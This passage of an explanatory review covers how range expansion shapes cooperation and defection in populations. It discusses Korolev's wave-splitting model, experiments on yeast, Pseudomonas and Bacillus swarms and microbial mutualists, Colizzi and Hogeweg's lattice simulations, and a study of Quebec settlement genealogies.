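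This enrichment can take a long time if selection is slow compared with growth, and the wave accelerates as it happens. In another of Korolev's examples, an evenly mixed front starts at a speed of about 0.045, while pure cooperators would advance at 0.58. The mixed wave makes up much of the difference but never quite reaches the higher speed. Biologists usually explain accelerating invasions by the evolution of better dispersal, faster reproduction or adaptation to the new habitat. Korolev points out that a slow change in the mixture at the front could have the same effect.

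### When the wave splits

A wave will split if a few defectors added to a front of pure cooperators cannot increase while keeping pace with the front, which then leaves them behind. Otherwise, the defectors will multiply until they form a mixed wave with the cooperators.

Korolev solved one case exactly. The wave splits if

n̄/K > (1 − √(1 − v_i²/v_c²))/2.

The speeds in the table give v_i/v_c = 0.64, which makes the right-hand side about 0.12. Cooperators would therefore escape if the density below which defectors are excluded were more than about 12% of the carrying capacity. The required density is about 2% of the carrying capacity when defectors invade at 0.3 times the cooperators' speed, rises to 28% at 0.9 times, and approaches 50% as the two speeds become equal.

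The exact solution assumes that the Allee threshold is zero, that defectors do not affect how fast the population grows, and that defectors cannot survive below the critical density. The equations also leave out chance and treat the population as continuous.

The assumption about survival is strong. The mixed wave in the table has a critical density of 20%, well above 12%, yet it did not split. Defectors in that run were at a heavy disadvantage below the critical density, but some that strayed into the sparse zone could survive for a while. The Allee threshold was also above zero. The formula therefore correctly identifies what helps cooperators to escape, but its numerical predictions do not hold for populations that break its assumptions.

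Whether defectors slow population growth matters less for the splitting test. Close to the point of splitting, the front consists almost entirely of cooperators, with too few defectors to affect its speed.

### How defectors keep pace

In the mixed wave, defectors travel at a speed of 0.66, 50% faster than they can invade settled cooperators, even though selection works against them at the tip. Migration from crowded places to sparse ones gives them this extra speed.

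Suppose that each deme sends 5% of its members to each neighbour. A full deme of 100, half of them defectors, sends five migrants to each side, and on average 2.5 of them are defectors. If the next deme holds 100 cooperators and has another full deme of cooperators beyond it, defectors make up 2.5% of its population after one round of migration. If the next deme is at the edge of the range and holds just ten cooperators, defectors make up about 18%.

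In the equation for the share of defectors, this effect is the middle term on the right:

∂p/∂t = D ∂²p/∂x² + 2D(∂ln n/∂x)(∂p/∂x) + s·p(1 − p)(p* − p).

The term carries the composition of crowded places forward, at a speed that depends on how steeply density falls relative to the density itself. When the Allee threshold is zero, this speed is 2v_c(1 − n/K), which equals the speed of the front where the population is at half its carrying capacity and is higher further out. Defectors that can live at densities below half the carrying capacity are therefore carried forward fast enough to keep up with the front. This agrees with the exact condition for the wave to split, which never requires a critical density above half the carrying capacity.

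Defectors that invade settled cooperators get no such push because the density ahead of them is no lower than the density behind. Once a wide, full stretch of cooperators separates them from the front, the defectors can advance only at v_i. A split therefore tends to last if no defectors remain ahead of the gap.

### Splitting by chance

In Korolev's equations, a stretch of cooperators placed in front of a mixed population pulls ahead at first but may not stay ahead, because a tiny fraction of a defector can reach the front and grow there until the mixed wave returns. If the model instead tracks whole individuals, the head start can keep cooperators ahead when v_c exceeds v_i and the stretch of cooperators is much longer than the zones over which the two waves rise and fall.

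Random births and deaths can also create such a stretch. Korolev argues that a split is inevitable whenever v_c exceeds v_i, because a fluctuation will eventually leave enough pure cooperators at the front. A second fluctuation is unlikely to undo the split, since the stretch keeps growing.

In a simulated line of 1,000 sites with room for 100 individuals each, the split came after about 10,000 generations. The average wait for the split grew roughly exponentially with the number of individuals per site. Faster migration also lengthened the wait, because it spread the front over more sites and so included more individuals in it.

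The payoffs in this simulation were R = 2.5, S = 1.5, T = 2.65 and P = 1. Since S exceeds P, the game is a snowdrift game, and a well-mixed population would settle at about 77% cooperators. Fluctuations could produce a front of pure defectors as well as one of pure cooperators, and under the simulation's rules both would advance at the same speed. But a rare cooperator among defectors has a 50% advantage in births, compared with only 6% for a rare defector among cooperators. According to the speed formulas, cooperators would invade a defector front at about twice the speed of that front, so they would soon catch up and end any lead the defectors had gained. Defectors would invade a cooperator front at only about 0.7 times its speed, so a lead that cooperators gain by chance can last.

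Mutation limits how long the pure stretch can become, because new defectors can arise inside it. If μ is the rate at which cooperators mutate into defectors, Korolev estimates the typical length as

√((v_c − v_i)/(μK·s·p*)).

With 100 individuals per site, a lead that grows by 0.01 sites per generation, a defector advantage of 0.003 and one mutation per million births, the pure stretch would reach about 180 sites before a successful mutant arose in it. A mutation rate a hundred times lower would make the stretch ten times longer. This estimate applies where the wave splits without help from chance. Where the split requires a chance fluctuation, the time until that fluctuation also matters.

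### Yeast in a line of wells

In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) tested whether living cells behave this way. The experiment, from Gore's group, used yeast cooperators and defectors whose success depended on both their frequency and their density. The yeast spread along a line of wells that formed a metapopulation, a set of separate local populations linked by migration.

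Expansion made cooperators more common at the front of the growing population, which corresponds to the enrichment of the mixed wave in Korolev's model. It also let them outrun an invading wave of defectors, which corresponds to the difference between v_c and v_i in that model.

In *Eco-evolutionary feedback during range expansions* (2014), a later account of this work, Korolev, Datta and Gore report that yeast expanded in both of the ways the model predicted. Either cooperators and defectors spread together as a mixed wave, or cooperators went first and defectors followed. The model's main qualitative prediction therefore holds in yeast.

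Datta and colleagues used a single line of wells, which has no sectors side by side, so their results are also evidence that cooperators can gain at a front without sideways competition.

It is less clear whether a harsh environment helps cooperators outrun defectors, because the effect depends on which quantities in the model the environment changes most. If poor conditions slow growth and selection in the same proportion, v_c and v_i fall together and their ratio stays the same. If poor conditions instead raise the Allee threshold, v_c falls while v_i hardly changes, which makes a split harder. For example, doubling the threshold from 10% to 20% of the carrying capacity would cut v_c by a quarter and raise v_i/v_c from 0.64 to about 0.85. Harsh conditions could still help if they widened the sparse zone in which cooperators have the advantage.

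### How much of this applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The runs in the table and the simulation of chance splitting are all snowdrift games in dense populations, where both types would coexist even without expansion. Outrunning defectors therefore increases the share of cooperators, but they would have survived anyway. The same is true of the yeast in the line of wells, whose defectors depended on cooperators for food.

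The mechanism does not, however, require cooperators and defectors to coexist in the interior. The splitting test concerns a few defectors among cooperators, and the formula for v_i also works when p* is above 1. A species could therefore play a Prisoner's Dilemma when crowded, with defectors eventually eliminating every cooperator in the interior, and still produce a front of pure cooperators if it has a low-density zone where selection favours them strongly enough. But then the game at the tip is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperators win there because cooperating is the better strategy for the individual.

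In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors have the advantage at every density, including at the tip of the wave. Without drift, a neutral type keeps its share of the front, so a type with an advantage everywhere must increase there. Only drift, not selection, can therefore put cooperators in front.

Van Dyken and colleagues' simulated strip, one deme wide, is an example of this strict case. Cooperators that have taken over its tip by chance stay ahead of the defectors behind them if, as shown earlier,

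(1 + b)/2 > c.

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, defectors invade at only 27% of the speed at which cooperators advance. In terms of the four general payoffs, T must be less than 2R for cooperators to outrun defectors. The worked example (R = 0.3, T = 0.5) meets this condition by a smaller margin, with defectors invading at 82% of the cooperators' speed.

The condition does not include P. It compares cooperators in front with the defectors behind them, so it does not show how cooperators got to the front or whether they would advance faster than a front of pure defectors.

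Cooperators are much less likely to take over the tip by chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the snowdrift game, for two reasons. The first is that they have less time. In a snowdrift game, selection keeps both types in the population, so a favourable fluctuation can take 10,000 generations to arrive. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 0.1, selection alone would reduce cooperators from half the front to 1% in about 46 generations. Cooperators must take over the tip before then, which in practice requires few founders.

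The other difference is that a front of pure defectors is also permanent. Cooperators behind it have no advantage when rare, so they cannot invade it as they would in a snowdrift game. Each narrow front therefore ends up with only one type, and selection makes that type more likely to be defectors. This agrees with the narrow-strip simulations, in which cooperators never gained on average.

Cooperators could still gain some territory from their speed if many narrow fronts advanced separately. Suppose 10 of 100 fronts became purely cooperative and the rest purely defecting. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the cooperators would advance 18% faster and hold about 11.6% of the newly settled ground. If only nine fronts became cooperative, they would still hold about 10.5%. The gain is small, and a higher cost would reduce both the number of cooperative fronts and their lead in speed.

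To outrun defectors, cooperators also need empty ground to expand into. Korolev suggests that frequent local extinctions, such as those caused by forest fires, could keep supplying it, and cites an earlier model by Sella and Lachmann in which cooperation persists in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma through a cycle of cooperators, defectors and extinction. Defectors may also create the empty ground themselves. In *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, travelling waves form when cooperating is costly enough. Selfish individuals leave behind empty space that cooperators can expand into again, so the chase can continue within a limited area.

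## Where expansion fails to protect cooperation

Range expansion can also destroy cooperation. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2024) put a cooperative bacterium through repeated cycles of expansion on solid medium. Defectors invaded there but not in well-mixed liquid cultures. Van Dyken and colleagues had found the reverse in yeast, where cooperators became less common in liquid and more common on agar.

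### Swarms that carry their defectors along

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can swarm, with masses of cells moving together across a surface. To do so, the cells secrete a surfactant, a slippery substance that forms a thin film for them to swim in. The surfactant is a public good that takes a lot of material to make, since its mass can exceed a fifth of the cells' own. Swarming colonies become about seven times as populous as colonies of mutants that cannot make it.

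According to Duke University's account of the experiment, the colonies easily filled a whole plate at first. Over successive rounds, cells that relied on their neighbours' surfactant became more common, until the colonies had stunted arms or did not expand at all. These defectors evolved during the experiment, a case that the work with yeast colonies did not test.

Luo and colleagues found that expansion prolongs cooperative swarming, during which cooperators are vulnerable to defectors. A longer swarming phase can greatly increase the defectors' share of the population. For example, if defectors started at 1% and gained 10% on cooperators in every generation of swarming, they would reach 54% after five cycles with ten such generations per cycle, and 99% with twenty.

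Liquid may have protected cooperators because the cost of cooperation, c, was low there. *P. aeruginosa* normally makes surfactant only when it has carbon to spare, so a defector saves little by not making any. If expansion keeps cells growing while they make surfactant, defectors can turn the saving into extra offspring, and c would be higher on the surface than in the flask. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, a drug imposed most of the cost in both settings. The *Pseudomonas* result is therefore good evidence that expansion can raise c, but weaker evidence about the effect of expansion when c stays the same.

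Defectors can also keep up with the edge of a swarm. *Co-Swarming and Local Collapse* describes mutants of *P. aeruginosa* that lacked genes for quorum sensing, the chemical signalling that switches on many shared products when cells are crowded. When the mutants swarmed with normal cells, the mutants were usually the majority at the advancing front after 24 hours, or roughly 30 to 50 generations. The mutations that saved the most energy produced the largest majorities.

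*Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates limit the spread of swarming deficient cheats* (Belcijan Pandur, Kraigher and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly such a collapse can happen. The researchers mixed equal parts of a normal *B. subtilis* strain and a mutant that could not make surfactin, the species' surfactant, then put a 2 µl drop on a plate and let it swarm for 24 hours. They took 20 small cores of agar from the swarm's edge, shook the cells loose and put 2 µl of the cell suspension on a fresh plate.

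The first swarm covered the plate. The second was smaller, and mutants usually made up more than 80% of the cells at its edge. In the third round, the cells did not move beyond where the team had placed them. The team ran the test three times with six populations each. Another six populations, which started without mutants, could still swarm after 20 rounds.

A small advantage for the mutants, about 4% per generation, is enough to cause this collapse. This estimate comes from the ratio of mutants to normal cells, which rose from 1:1 to at least 4:1 in two rounds of about 17.5 generations each.

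Pure cooperators had a very large speed advantage because the defector mutants could not swarm on their own. This did not protect cooperation, because defectors could move in the surfactant that cooperators made. Swarming cells probably mix far more than yeast cells, so the two types had little chance to separate. The slow *Raoultella* mutant also gained frontier from a faster strain, but it did so while occupying separate sectors.

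The researchers made separation even harder by shaking the cells together after each round, which broke up any sectors that had formed. The yeast colonies, in contrast, grew undisturbed for a week. An uninterrupted *B. subtilis* swarm might have ended differently.

### What a rival strain changed

Mutants gained less where their swarm met a less closely related strain. In *B. subtilis*, swarms of close relatives merge when they meet, but swarms of more distant strains form a visible boundary. Belcijan Pandur and colleagues started a swarm of mutants and cooperators 3 cm from a second swarm and sampled the mixture where the two swarms met. They measured the mutants' gain by dividing the final ratio of mutants to cooperators by the starting ratio.

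A separate experiment tested whether poor swarmers would evolve when starting with cooperators alone, over 20 rounds (about 350 generations) against the same opponent.

| Opposing swarm | Mutants' gain (opposite the cooperators' own strain = 1) | Populations in which poor swarmers evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' own strain | 1 | 3 of 12 |
| Close relative | 1.24 | 8 of 14 |
| Less related strain PS-218 | 0.34 | 2 of 13 |
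| Less related strain PS-196 | 0.57 | Not tested |

The measure of gain is imprecise. In a control that mixed two surfactin-producing strains and no defectors, contact with PS-218 changed the result by a factor of about 1.4. But the two less related strains changed the mutants' gain by more than this, and in the opposite direction.

The long experiment gives weaker support for the idea that relatedness matters. Poor swarmers evolved more often opposite the close relative than opposite the less related strain, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.046). They also evolved about as rarely opposite the cooperators' own strain as opposite the less related one, although the cooperators' own strain should have had the same effect as a close relative. None of these populations stopped swarming.

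Belcijan Pandur and colleagues do not know how the rival strain reduced the mutants' advantage. Cells without surfactin may be more easily harmed by the rival's surfactin, or cells at the boundary may take up DNA from the rival and repair the lost gene. In either case, cooperators would benefit because the rival harms defectors or provides the DNA that repairs them, and cooperators would not need to separate from defectors themselves.

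### When demixing separates partners

Single-type sectors protect cooperators that can benefit from their own type. In a mutualism, two types each supply something that the other lacks, so demixing deprives both of what they need. But according to *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes*, this exchange tends to keep the two types mixed.

Müller, Neugeboren and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion*, tested whether this exchange is strong enough to keep partners together at a frontier. They grew two strains of baker's yeast that fed each other. They added different amounts of the exchanged nutrients to the agar to weaken the strains' dependence on each other or make it one-sided.

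Strong mutualism suppressed demixing. When the mutualism was weak or one-sided, drift separated the strains even though they still benefited from each other, and the colonies grew more slowly as a result.

The ratio cmN²/8, which compares selection with demixing, suggests why the same frontier is unlikely to suit both kinds of cooperation. For mutualists, the strength of the selection that restores the mixture takes the place of c. Mutualists need a high ratio, so that selection can keep them together. Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma need a low one, so that they can form sectors before defectors eliminate them. (The formula comes from a model in which selection always favours one type, so it is only a rough guide for mutualists.)

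One-sided dependence makes separation more likely if it shifts the stable mixture away from equal shares. If ten founders are drawn at random, the chance that one partner is missing is 0.2% for an even mixture and 35% for a 90:10 mixture.

Separation matters less to partners that exchange nutrients if they can also get those nutrients elsewhere, but then they benefit less from cooperating. *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial mutualists and their parasites* describes two bacterial strains that each leaked an amino acid the other could not make. In a medium without these amino acids, the strains could grow only together. When the researchers added both amino acids, each strain could grow alone, and the two mainly competed.

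Migration helps mutualists by bringing separated partners back together, whereas it harms cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma by bringing defectors to them. In the model from *Public good diffusion limits microbial mutualism* (2014), more cell migration stabilised the mutualism, but the mutualism broke down once the exchanged products diffused too quickly. This is probably because fast diffusion lets cells use products from distant partners, so selection no longer favours cells that stay near a partner. A difference in diffusion rate between the two products could also favour one species strongly enough to destroy the cooperation.

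A colony on a dish advances along a line, while a population growing in three dimensions advances along a surface. Lavrentovich and Nelson (2013), in *Asymmetric Mutualism in Two- and Three-Dimensional Range Expansions*, found that demixing is much weaker in three dimensions, which makes it easier for mutualists to stay together. It should also make it harder for cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma to escape defectors, although Lavrentovich and Nelson studied mutualism and not this case.

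### Meeting before a defector gets in the way

Mutualists that start apart have to grow into contact before a defector fills the space between them. Los, Fecker and colleagues (2025), in *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium*, simulated two types of cooperator, A and B, and a defector that used the products of both. A cell's growth depended on how many neighbours supplied something it needed. With n such neighbours, cooperators grew at

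μ(1 + bn/(2.5 + n) − c),

and defectors grew at the same rate without the −c. Here μ is the growth rate of a defector on its own, and b and c are the benefit and cost as fractions of μ.

With b = 5.6 and c = 0.2, a cooperator with no partner nearby grows at 0.8μ, slower than a lone defector. A cooperator with two partner cells beside it grows at 3.3μ. Raising c to 0.7 reduces the lone cooperator's rate to 0.3μ, so it takes much longer to reach a partner.

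Los and colleagues placed ten cells of each type at random on a patch 50 µm across and let the population grow to 10,000 cells. Runs with the same costs and benefits could end with almost no defectors or almost only defectors. The time at which an A cell first touched a B cell explained most of this variation. For a given benefit, it predicted the final share of defectors better than the cost did.

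For each benefit, the cooperators could form a majority only if they met by a certain time. A higher benefit made this time later because cooperators grew faster once they were together. But in runs that started with one cell of each type, a high cost let the defector grow between the cooperators before they met, and then a higher benefit did not help them.

The team tested the idea with three strains of *Lactococcus cremoris*, a bacterium that ferments milk. Strain A split lactose and released glucose, which strain B needed. B broke down casein, a milk protein, into amino acids, which A needed. The third strain, the defector, could use lactose but depended on B for amino acids. A and the defector therefore competed to be close to B.

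Los and colleagues varied the starting ratio of defectors to A cells to change how soon A and B would meet. After about four days on agar, defectors made up as little as 20% of the cells when A had started out much more common than defectors, and almost 70% when A had started out much rarer. A low dose of an antibiotic that slowed only A raised the defectors' share, as a higher cost did in the simulations.

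Mixtures with only 1% B were an exception. They ended with about 50% defectors, even when A greatly outnumbered the defectors. In matching simulations, B still met A, but at only one site. By the time the cooperators had grown out from that site, defectors already occupied much of the colony.

The experiment supports the idea less directly than the simulations do. Los and colleagues did not measure when cells first touched on the plates. Changing the ratio of defectors to A also changed the number of A cells, so A might have done better simply because it was more common. But results for starting mixtures with 10% and 25% defectors mostly fell on the same curve, which suggests that the ratio mattered more than the defectors' initial share.

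In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single cooperator can found a productive sector because its descendants help one another. Early contact with another sector of cooperators does not have the same value here, because neither sector was missing a partner.

### When the empty ground runs out

Even cooperators that win a frontier eventually run out of space. In Xu and Van Dyken's yeast experiments, cooperators persisted through repeated rounds of settlement and collision, and their long-run share depended partly on the distance between founding cells. Lattice simulations gave broadly similar results.

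The starting distance between colonies could affect how long defectors take to cancel the cooperators' lead. Suppose a cooperator colony and a defector colony start at opposite ends of a gap and grow towards each other. If cooperators advance 18% faster, they will have filled 54% of the gap when the colonies meet. To cancel this lead, defectors would have to take over about 4% of the gap, which is 0.04 mm if the founders started 1 mm apart but 0.4 mm if they started 10 mm apart. At the same invasion speed, defectors would take ten times as long to cross the wider strip.

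Cooperators should therefore do best when founders are far apart and the next round of settlement begins soon after colonies collide. If founders are close together, colonies meet before the cooperators' faster growth has gained them much territory. If colonies stay in contact for a long time, defectors can keep spreading into cooperator territory, provided cells are still reproducing.

Xu and Van Dyken's cycle must provide new space for each round. In *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, Enrico Sandro Colizzi and Paulien Hogeweg simulated a population in which defectors clear the space themselves. Individuals lived on a square lattice, where they could reproduce into empty neighbouring sites, move or die. Each produced some amount of a public good, which it shared equally with the eight sites around it. Mutation could change this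 amount, so the population did not begin with fixed cooperators and defectors.

A unit of public good brought a total benefit of 10, of which the producer received a ninth, or about 1.1. Producing more was therefore a net loss to the individual whenever a unit cost more than that. Colizzi and Hogeweg varied the cost and let production evolve:

| Cost per unit, c | Benefit-to-cost ratio | What evolved |
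|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 6.7 or more | Production rose steadily |
| 2 to 3 | 5 to 3.3 | Production fell to the minimum needed for survival |
| Above 3 | Below 3.3 | A majority produced a lot and a minority almost nothing |

The usual effect of clustering explains the first two rows. At low cost, individuals gained enough from their own production and from productive neighbours. At moderate cost, clustering was not enough, and more selfish individuals won.

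When the cost of cooperating was high, the population first became so selfish that it died out over large areas. The survivors expanded into the gaps and split into two lineages, with cooperators at the front of each moving wave and defectors behind them. Once defectors had replaced the cooperators in an area, the defectors could no longer reproduce, and their deaths left empty ground for other cooperators.

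In Colizzi and Hogeweg's model, raising the cost of cooperation made defectors spread faster, which opened up more space. Cooperators then competed mainly to fill that space quickly, which favoured those that produced more. This effect was self-limiting, because more productive cooperators also filled the space sooner. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the population, only selfish individuals gained and everyone died out. The lattice also had to be much larger than the waves, so that some cooperators always survived elsewhere.

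This solution works only if defectors cannot survive without cooperators. The yeast defectors studied by Van Dyken and colleagues could, so they would have kept occupying the ground after eliminating cooperators, leaving no gaps. The model is more relevant to organisms that cannot reproduce without the public good, such as microbes that need shared iron-collecting molecules where iron is scarce.

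### Families at the edge of settlement

Quanta Magazine suggested that population expansion might also affect human behaviour. There is evidence that a human frontier can have a large effect on later generations. In 2011, Claudia Moreau and colleagues used genealogies to study the settlement of the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region of Quebec, and found that people who had lived on or near the edge of settlement contributed more to the region's later population than people in the older core. This is probably because women at the edge had more children who went on to have families of their own.

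An inherited trait that happened to be common at the edge could therefore have spread with these families, as in gene surfing.

The genealogies record births, marriages and places, but not who helped whom or what helpers gave up, so they are not evidence that expansion favours cooperation. They cannot show whether cooperative families had more children than uncooperative ones, or whether families at the edge simply had more land. People can also learn to cooperate or stop cooperating during their lives, so a family's growth need not spread its founders' behaviour. To test the mechanism in people, researchers would have to compare neighbouring settlements with similar land but different levels of cooperation, and find out whether the more cooperative ones expanded faster and stayed cooperative as they grew.
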